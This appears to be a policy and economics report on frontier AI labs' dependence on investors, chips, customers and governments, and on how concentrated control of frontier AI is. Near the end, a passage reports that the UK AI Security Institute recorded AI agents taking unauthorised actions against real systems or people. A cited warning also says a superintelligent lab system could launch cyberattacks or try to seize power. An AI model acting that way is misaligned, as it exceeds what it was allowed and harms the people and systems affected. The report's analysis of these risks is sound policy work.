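Mistral could do more research with the chips than it could buy with the rent from them. The 79 million GPU-hours sold in this example are about one and a half to three times what Large 4 probably took, including experiments. Renting out chips therefore makes sense for Mistral only if it could not otherwise afford them or keep them busy. With a long contract from a customer as rich as Microsoft, a lab can get banks to finance more chips, which it can use itself once the contract ends. Until then, the lab cannot use those chips, even if a rival's new model makes a larger training run urgent.

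Computing sales also make Mistral's revenue harder to interpret. In April the company forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). Renting out 10,000 chips at $4 an hour would bring in $26 million a month, about a third of that total, even if no one used a Mistral model.

Hosting other companies' models keeps customers who prefer those models on Mistral's servers, but if most customers chose rivals' models, Mistral would have less reason to pay for its own research. So far the company seems to be using computing sales to support research, and Deutscher reports that it will spend its new capital on computing for training. If the share of its chips used for research fell year after year, Mistral would be turning into a cloud company.

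### The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their merger agreement on 16 September 2026. Cohere's shareholders will get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by Mukherjee and Pasquini. At the reported value of $20 billion, Aleph Alpha's owners would receive shares worth about $2 billion.

CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue at less than €1 million, so sales were not why Cohere wanted the company. Heise's *AI Collaboration* reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, cited the German company's experience with small models and European languages, and its access to European authorities, as reasons for the deal.

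The companies call the deal a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that a person familiar with it said in April that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. heise also expected Cohere, the Canadian company, to have the final say. Aleph Alpha leaders Ilhan Scheer and Samuel Weinbach will become chief operating officer and chief research officer, respectively. They could have real influence on the company's research, but that influence would depend on jobs that Cohere's board can take away.

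The deal therefore ends Aleph Alpha's independence. Its engineers are still building models, including Kolibri, a specialised language model for public agencies and industry. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) covered Kolibri in October. After the merger, Cohere will decide whether Kolibri gets a successor. Aleph Alpha had raised too little money to stay near the frontier alone, so its realistic alternative was probably to remain a software and consulting firm.

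Cohere gives up a tenth of its shares and grows to more than 1,000 employees. The greater risk to its independence comes from the partners paying for that growth.

The Schwarz Group has committed $600 million to Cohere's latest funding round. If Cohere raises the full amount, it would be worth about $25.5 billion and Schwarz's investment would buy 2.4% of it. Even if Schwarz owned all of Aleph Alpha, its total stake would be only about 10%. But Schwarz will also supply computing through its cloud business, Stackit, and could become a large customer, because it provides AI services to its own supermarkets. Schwarz plans to spend €11 billion on a data centre for up to 100,000 AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). A site of that size needs large tenants, which gives Cohere some bargaining power.

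Stackit may make Cohere more independent, because Cohere's earlier suppliers were American. Cohere couldn't get enough computing power in Canada to train its models and used infrastructure in the United States from companies such as Google, The Logic reported. It then agreed to become the main tenant of a new data centre in Ontario with the American company CoreWeave. The Canadian government is contributing up to C$240 million to this C$725 million project, according to *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from the country's industry ministry, so some public money supports a project that relies on an American supplier.

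Canada already owned part of Cohere through public investors. The Business Development Bank of Canada joined a funding round in 2025, and a public-sector pension fund had also invested, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The government's new investment of up to $1.14 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. Alongside the investment, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030, Dina reports.

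Germany is asking for commitments too. When the companies announced their plans in April, there were no fixed rules to protect European interests. In September Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The German government then decided to pay one euro for a stake with far-reaching special rights, according to Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. In return, Cohere commits to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is also considering a larger stake.

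A golden share often lets a government block a foreign takeover, which would help keep Cohere out of American ownership. The commitments described so far don't show whether Germany's stake includes that power. Those commitments could also make it harder for Cohere to cut costs. If it had to close a research centre, the Canadian and German governments would each have grounds to object to losing the one in their country.

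The reported conditions mostly concern where Cohere works, and none gives a government a say over which models it trains or releases. That could change if either government became a much larger shareholder or the company's main customer.

Cohere's customer base is broadening. By Dina's figures, it had 300 customers in the autumn, 20 times as many as a year earlier, while its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 165%. If the 15 or so customers it had a year earlier spent the same as before, they would still provide up to 38% of revenue. Bell is a customer, and its venture arm is now a shareholder.

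The merger still needed final regulatory approvals when the companies signed in September, and they expected to complete it before the end of 2026. If a regulator blocked it, Aleph Alpha would remain legally separate but lose its best prospect of paying for new models.

### Z.ai and MiniMax on the stock market

Z.ai and MiniMax instead listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million.

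The prospectuses for Z.ai's and MiniMax's IPOs show why the companies needed the money. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai's expenses exceeded its revenue by $285 million in the first half of 2025, or about $48 million a month. MiniMax lost $261 million in nine months, or $29 million a month. At those rates, the IPO proceeds would have covered Z.ai's losses for about a year and MiniMax's for less than two years.

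A high share price then made it much easier to raise more money. When Z.ai was worth $80 billion in June, it could in principle have raised $800 million by issuing new shares equal to 1% of the company. That is more than it raised in the listing, and no single investor would have gained control. If the price fell by 90%, raising the same amount would take new shares equal to about 10% of the company, and Z.ai might again have to accept conditions from a large investor.

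Public shareholders can't usually tell a lab which model to build, but they can sell their shares after poor results. That may push Z.ai towards products that sell quickly and away from research that takes years. Rivals can also see how much it spends from its regular financial reports. MiniMax's founders have shares with extra votes, so they can resist more of the pressure from shareholders.

Both companies still have powerful earlier investors. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own models, hold shares in both, and investment funds of several Chinese cities have backed Z.ai. An investor like Alibaba or Tencent might support a lab for years but oppose a product that competes with its own.

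American restrictions affect Z.ai most directly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology, including Nvidia chips. Z.ai has since trained an image model on Huawei chips, so it has an alternative for some work. But Huawei's chips are less powerful, and Chinese labs compete for a limited supply of them.

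The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese developers of advanced AI, but the rules exempt publicly traded shares. Americans could therefore buy Z.ai shares after the company's listing, even though a private investment might have been illegal. The government could ban these purchases too, as it did in 2021 for the listed shares of companies it linked to the Chinese military.

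MiniMax is more exposed to foreign courts because it earned about 70% of its revenue outside mainland China before the listing. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in California in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo. A court order against Hailuo could hurt MiniMax's sales even if its chip supply were secure.

### Labs that American companies bought

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team, and the combined group now develops Gemini. Google dropped its company-wide pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

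DeepMind's researchers gained far more computing power than a small British company could have bought, and became one of the strongest AI teams in the world. They also lost control over how Google would use their work. The founders' conditions gave them some influence at first, but a parent company that provides all the funding can later revise those conditions.

Yoshua Bengio and several partners founded Element AI in Montreal in 2016. It raised $257 million, partly from Quebec's public pension manager, but the American software company ServiceNow bought it in late 2020 for about $230 million. ServiceNow mainly wanted the researchers and technology, and it wound down most of the work for outside customers.

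A home government can sometimes block a foreign takeover. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, which builds AI agents on other developers' models. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

Governments find it harder to stop an American company from hiring a lab's staff than from buying the lab, because investment laws mostly cover purchases of shares and assets. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an American lab, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. A similar deal could take most of the staff from a lab in Paris or Toronto.

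### The five dependencies compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how strongly each dependency could bind the lab today.

| Dependency | Mistral | Cohere with Aleph Alpha | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and board rights | Low: no new investor is near control | Medium: Schwarz, Canada and German special rights | Medium: rivals and city funds among its investors | Medium: rivals own shares, but founders have extra votes |
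| Chips and cloud | High for chips, low for cloud | High for chips, medium for cloud | High: US suppliers need licences | High: relies on scarce chips |
| A few large customers | Medium: about 125 large companies | Medium, probably falling | Medium: mostly large installations | Low: mostly consumers |
| Know-how from others | Low: trains its own base models | Low: trains its own base models | Medium: builds on DeepSeek's published methods | High, if Anthropic's accusation is right |
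| Home and foreign law | Medium: US export rules affect its chips | Medium: commitments to two governments | High: Chinese controls and US restrictions | High: Chinese controls and foreign lawsuits |

The know-how ratings leave out coding agents because outsiders can't tell how much these labs rely on American ones. Mistral has its own agent, Vibe, so suddenly losing access to American agents should be less damaging.

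Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million disputed exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. If that is accurate, MiniMax has relied heavily on a rival that wants to stop it from doing so. Z.ai's use of DeepSeek's methods is safer because DeepSeek can't withdraw a paper others have already read, though it could stop publishing new ones.

### Surviving without independence

A company can survive long after it stops being an independent developer of models. Aleph Alpha still had customers after it gave up on frontier models, and Mistral could probably support itself with revenue from its data centres if it never trained another model. DeepMind, by contrast, stopped being an independent company but became a much stronger developer.

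A stricter test is whether a lab could train and release its next model if its most powerful partner objected. Mistral probably could, as long as its existing chips kept running. Cohere could too, although it might lose several months if it had to leave Schwarz's or CoreWeave's servers. Z.ai and MiniMax could defy most individual shareholders, but not the Chinese government. Aleph Alpha will fail this test once the merger is complete.

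The difference between hosting models and developing them matters to customers who are paying for control. If Mistral gave up research and hosted Chinese models, a ministry that uses its servers would still have a European supplier, but the ministry would depend on a Chinese lab for the next model.

### What money can and cannot change

A lab can reduce its dependence on a few customers by hiring more sales staff and engineers, which usually takes a year or two to show results. Reducing its dependence on a cloud provider takes longer because the lab has to build data centres or sign contracts with several providers. The lab can avoid relying on another developer's base model by training its own, which costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but it may still need the leading labs' discoveries to keep up.

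Raising money from investors does less to reduce a lab's dependence on its owners, because it creates new obligations. A lab can limit the problem by raising money from many small investors or by growing until revenue covers its costs. DeepSeek's founder avoided outside investors for years by funding the lab himself, but very few founders can afford to do that.

Moving headquarters also costs money, and a lab's former home state may still have power over it, as Manus discovered. A lab can hire lawyers and lobbyists to argue for better rules, but the government still makes the decision.

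Dependence on American chips will last longest. The main alternatives to Nvidia for large-scale training come from AMD, Google and Amazon, which are also American. Designing a competitive AI chip takes several years, and the designer then needs scarce manufacturing capacity and memory. Huawei sells an alternative, its Ascend AI chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them anywhere in the world could violate American export rules.

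A lab can buy extra chips now in case a ban later cuts off its supply. Mistral used 3,800 chips to train Large 4, so the 13,800 at its site near Paris could train several more models of that size. But if a leading lab kept quadrupling its computing power every year, two years without new chips would cut Mistral's computing power relative to that lab to one-sixteenth of what it is now.

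## How many actors would control frontier AI

The number of actors that control frontier AI ranges from one to many thousands, depending on the kind of control. Counting labs gives only part of the answer because labs and their users depend on others. For example, a ministry that runs Mistral's models depends on Mistral for new ones. Mistral needs chips from Nvidia, and the American government can stop Nvidia from shipping them.

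### Four ways to count

| What to count | Number in late 2026 | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that train frontier models | 3 on a strict count, about 6 on a generous one | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then Meta, xAI and Moonshot |
| Large owners of AI computing | About 6 in the United States, plus a few in China | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX |
| States able to stop access to a frontier model | 1 on the strict count of labs, 2 on the generous one | The United States, then China |
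| Organisations able to run a capable open model | Probably thousands | Companies, ministries, universities and cloud hosts |

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of the AI market, also counts three major companies selling model access to businesses in April. A more generous count adds Meta and xAI, which Epoch AI places among the five developers with the most computing power, and Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best closed model in October. Some lists are much longer. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and AMI Labs, for which it lists no model.

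The number of labs at any fixed level of capability rises quickly. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large models. But OpenAI and a few others had advanced further by then, so the group at the frontier was still small.

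By Epoch AI's estimate, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, together used 15% to 20%. If the two labs' computing grew a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% of it within five years, leaving little for everyone else. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

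In June the American government cut off Fable 5 for the whole world with one letter. The Chinese government could probably do the same to Moonshot's hosted service and forbid the lab to release more weights. Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Those copies explain the large number in the last row. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes and needs at least four servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. Renting the chips at $3 to $5 an hour each would cost $840,000 to $1.4 million a year. Nobody keeps a register of organisations that can afford this, but more than 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone, so a figure in the thousands is plausible.

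### How concentrated each layer is

Simple counts treat a giant and a small supplier alike. Economists correct for this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and multiplies the total by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry:

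| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models, by company | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Release of frontier models, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the models, the least concentrated part of the industry, while the real bottlenecks are in chips and minerals.

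The figure for models probably makes that market look more open than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, where Chinese developers had about 66% of use in July 2026. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those purchases don't appear in the data. In August, annualised revenue was about $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, and no other company that mainly develops models came close. Measured by revenue, this group is as concentrated as a market with about two equal suppliers. The calculation excludes Google because its Gemini revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

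### Why the number of leaders may stay small

In most industries, a bigger market has room for more companies, but some industries remain concentrated however large they get. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton argues that the important difference is in their sunk costs, meaning money a company can't recover if it leaves the market.

Take a simple market with total sales *S*, where each of *n* equal companies earns *S*/*n*² before paying a sunk cost *F*. New companies enter until those earnings only just cover the cost, so

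*n* = √(*S* ÷ *F*)

With sales of $100 billion and a sunk cost of $4 billion per company, the market has room for five companies. If sales quadruple and the cost stays the same, it has room for ten. This is roughly how an industry like salt works, because the cost of a plant doesn't depend much on how many people buy salt.

In other industries, companies can win customers by spending more on advertising or research. Winning them is worth more in a larger market, so each company has a reason to spend more. If the sunk cost also quadruples, to $16 billion, the market still has room for only five companies. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of the theory's predictions in data on advertising and research. In particular, as the market grew, the minimum level of concentration fell more slowly where companies could escalate their spending.

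Frontier AI fits the second pattern well, since a lab can spend almost any amount to improve its next model. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs reduce the number of labs a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. In 2024, they were unsure whether costs or the market would grow faster. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the two are growing at similar rates. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and its revenue growth of 47% in the third quarter of 2026 would compound to 4.7-fold over a year. If revenue growth keeps slowing and spending growth doesn't, the market will support fewer labs.

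They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. Sutton's theory doesn't depend on this effect, but the effect would make the market even more concentrated.

Two features of AI weaken the comparison. Followers can copy much of what a leader discovers, which makes outspending them less rewarding. And a lab that gives up can rent out its chips, so it loses the money it spent on experiments but recovers some of what it spent on hardware.

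### A rough upper limit

A back-of-the-envelope calculation shows how many labs could pay for frontier research from sales alone. Let *R* be the yearly revenue of all frontier labs together, *m* the share left after the cost of serving customers, and *F* what one lab must spend on frontier R&D each year. All the labs' R&D has to come out of the money left over, so the number of labs *N* can't exceed

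*N* ≤ *m* × *R* ÷ *F*

The figures below are illustrative, and the last column rounds down to whole labs.

| Total revenue | Left after serving | One lab's R&D | Most labs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 3 |
| $240 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 6 |
| $240 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 3 |
| $120 billion | 75% | $20 billion | 4 |
| $120 billion | 50% | $40 billion | 1 |

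The second and third rows again illustrate Sutton's point that doubling the market doubles the number of labs only if the cost of competing stays the same.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the labs share the market equally. Suppose three labs in the first row instead have 60%, 25% and 15% of sales. After serving customers they have $36 billion, $15 billion and $9 billion left, and only the first can pay for $20 billion of R&D.

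The other two labs can keep going with outside money from a parent company, investors or a state. The second needs $5 billion a year and the third needs $11 billion, so $16 billion a year raises the number of frontier labs from one to three. The money has to be concentrated, because if a government divided $16 billion among 16 small labs, each would have $1 billion more and none would reach the frontier. South Korea's planned budget of about $3.3 billion for its frontier programme would cover two months of the R&D in this example.

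The real market already relies heavily on such support. Google can fund Gemini from its advertising business. OpenAI expects to spend more on compute this year than its annualised revenue in August, so it depends on investors. Only Anthropic seems close to funding its research from its own sales, and it has also raised enormous sums. If investors stopped providing money, the number of independent leaders could fall quickly, though Google would probably remain.

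### Why xAI rents chips to Anthropic

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked third in the world within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market, but later events suggest that staying in it is harder than entering.

xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, but Grok didn't attract enough users to fill it. CIO and Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* reports that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that some of its expensive hardware sat idle. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

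Anthropic had too little computing capacity. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at a rate equivalent to 80-fold a year in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It therefore rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity.

The arrangement has since grown, and Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month in December and could total $120.5 billion by 2029, according to 金融界's *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from Anthropic, more than from the US government.

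SpaceX has other tenants too. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) describes a contract worth $13.3 billion a year with an unnamed customer. In September, SpaceX's finance chief put all the leases at $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). The total is probably higher now, since Anthropic's payments alone will be about $37 billion a year from December.

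Leicht concludes that even companies near the frontier see no business case for second place. xAI's lease to Anthropic supports his conclusion, because xAI had chips, money and a famous founder, yet a large part of its computing earned more when rented to a rival. But xAI is still competing at the frontier. It kept Colossus 2 for its own models, although Anthropic rents part of that site too, and planned to expand it to the equivalent of about 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips.

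The rent may also help to pay for Grok. SpaceX's AI revenue overtook its satellite internet revenue in the third quarter (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). The AI division took in $7.56 billion but spent $16.44 billion on capital investments (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). The parent company or its lenders had to cover the difference. Some of that investment serves tenants, so outsiders can't tell how much supports xAI's own research.

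xAI's example is discouraging for a lab like Mistral. xAI could come second for a while because SpaceX could cover its losses and Anthropic wanted its chips. A smaller lab that failed at the frontier would have far fewer chips to rent out.

### How each strategy changes the numbers

Specialists such as Sarvam and DeepL don't change the number of frontier labs. They give customers another supplier for some tasks, which is useful if an American service disappears, but they have no say in what the most capable models can do or who may use them.

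Mistral and Cohere sell customers control over the models they use. This increases the number of organisations that can run a capable model safely on their own machines, but not the number of frontier labs. These customers are harder to cut off from AI, at least until they need a new model or new chips.

Fast-followers that release open weights increase the number of users the most, although their models are behind the frontier. They could also reduce the number of frontier labs by taking revenue that a third or fourth company would need to pay for frontier development. Suppose free models took $40 billion of the $120 billion market in the first example. The frontier labs would have $80 billion in revenue and $40 billion left after serving customers, enough for two labs instead of three.

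That effect disappears if a follower catches up. Moonshot came close in October, and a lab that leads for several generations would count as a frontier lab regardless of its licence. It would then also face frontier costs and have a strong reason to stop giving its weights away.

Leicht's coalition project would add one frontier lab, one large owner of computing power and one political bloc able to cut off access. Its members would not each be independent, because a small country could still be outvoted on how to use the model. If members also required their companies to buy from the project, the American labs would lose some of the revenue that funds their research.

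### The danger of too few

Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI came to do most cognitive work, concentration in this market would give the companies that control it unprecedented power, well beyond the economy. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, a security scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over taxes or online content. He adds that if a lab built a system far more intelligent than people, it could launch cyberattacks or try to seize power.

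The most dangerous case would be for a single lab and a single government to control frontier AI, since nobody else could check them. Having three labs in one country gives more protection against misconduct by a company, because customers and officials can turn to a competitor, but little against misconduct by that country's government, which has legal power over all three. For foreign customers, a second country with frontier labs may therefore be more valuable than a fourth American lab, although few European ministries would want to depend on China instead.

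Regulators could limit some of the harm without increasing the number of labs. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules like those for electricity companies, which must offer similar customers similar terms. Such a rule would have stopped a lab from refusing service to a competitor, but it would not have prevented the June cut-off, which the government ordered.

### Pacing, racing and open weights

One real advantage of having few leaders is that they can more easily agree to slow down. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, there is a 73% chance that three labs would all keep it, but only a 35% chance that ten would. With fewer labs, inspectors would also have fewer data centres to check.

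The number of actors controlling frontier AI matters for several proposals made in 2026. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block risky training and that labs should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

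Four people who between them lead most of the labs on the strict and generous lists could support the same idea within weeks. Getting similar support from dozens of labs in ten countries would be much harder. But followers outside the plan could catch up. The best Chinese open models are about two to eight months behind, so a wait of two to three months could erase the lead if the gap is at the low end of that range. The leaders might lose less ground than that, because followers learn from their releases and would have less to copy.

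David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against their competitors. The charge has some merit if complying costs the same for companies of any size. Testing and paperwork costing $100 million a year would be 0.5% of the R&D budget in the example above, but possibly more than Mistral spent on computing for Large 4. Applying the rules only above a high threshold of training compute would avoid most of this problem.

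More frontier projects could also make states race harder. In the causal diagram in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), one state sees another's progress as a threat and puts more electricity, chips and skilled workers into AI, and the other responds in the same way. At some point, either may find it cheaper to damage the other's data centres or supply chains than to build more of its own. The diagram has no measured quantities, so it shows how an arms race could develop but not how likely one is or whether a third or fourth project would make it worse.

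Having fewer actors would not end racing either, because two are enough for a race. OpenAI released seven model updates within 20 months of GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra note that several came shortly after a competitor took first place. A coalition lab would probably add to the pressure to race. But it could also give its governments a seat in talks about slowing down, since those in the lead would have little reason to negotiate with countries that had no frontier development of their own to slow.

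Open weights create a different problem because a developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. When Anthropic finds a fault in a model it hosts, it can change the model for everyone or switch it off. If someone discovers that a downloaded Moonshot model can help attack power stations, Moonshot can publish a warning and a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten test runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A developer can respond to such results before release, or afterwards if it still controls the only copies.

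The same feature protected users in June, when nobody could switch off Kimi K2.7. Open release therefore seems worth the risk for models whose worst uses are tolerable, but not for models that could cause a catastrophe. Governments could allow it only up to a tested level of dangerous capability, but this works only if every state with a strong open lab applies a similar limit.

### What middle powers can still influence

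Countries without a frontier lab can still make rules for the companies that sell there. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen address at least three of four areas: serious-risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are binding law, and the EU is the only one of the twenty that legally requires developers to test their models.

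Researchers disagree about how far the EU's rules reach. Some argue that the rules change little elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for European customers. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that keeping a separate version for Europe would cost too much. The first view is more convincing for transparency and paperwork, but the second is more convincing for testing before release, because a lab that finds a dangerous flaw while testing for European regulators will know about it in every market.

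The EU's influence also depends on AI companies wanting European customers. A lab can delay a release in Europe, and a European ban on the best models would also hurt European companies. Regulation is therefore better suited to raising safety standards than to securing access. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht is more sceptical and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

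The chip supply chain gives a few middle powers more leverage. The Netherlands has ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. If these places acted together, they could slow every frontier lab.

Akimitsu explains why this kind of leverage comes from refusing supply rather than raising prices. A higher input price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium, a metal used in some chips, makes up a ten-thousandth of a chip's cost, even a tenfold price increase adds less than 0.1%. But a factory that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. This kind of pressure has a precedent, since China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and stopped exports to the United States in 2024.

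If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines or South Korea withheld memory, the effect would be slow, since chips already in data centres would keep running. It would also be hard to target. ASML sells to chipmakers, not AI labs, so the Dutch government could not single out OpenAI or Anthropic without also hurting Mistral and Cohere. The American government can be more precise because it can name a single company or country in an export order. Middle powers could credibly threaten to withhold machines or memory in response to a long ban on chips, but hardly in response to a three-week suspension of one model.
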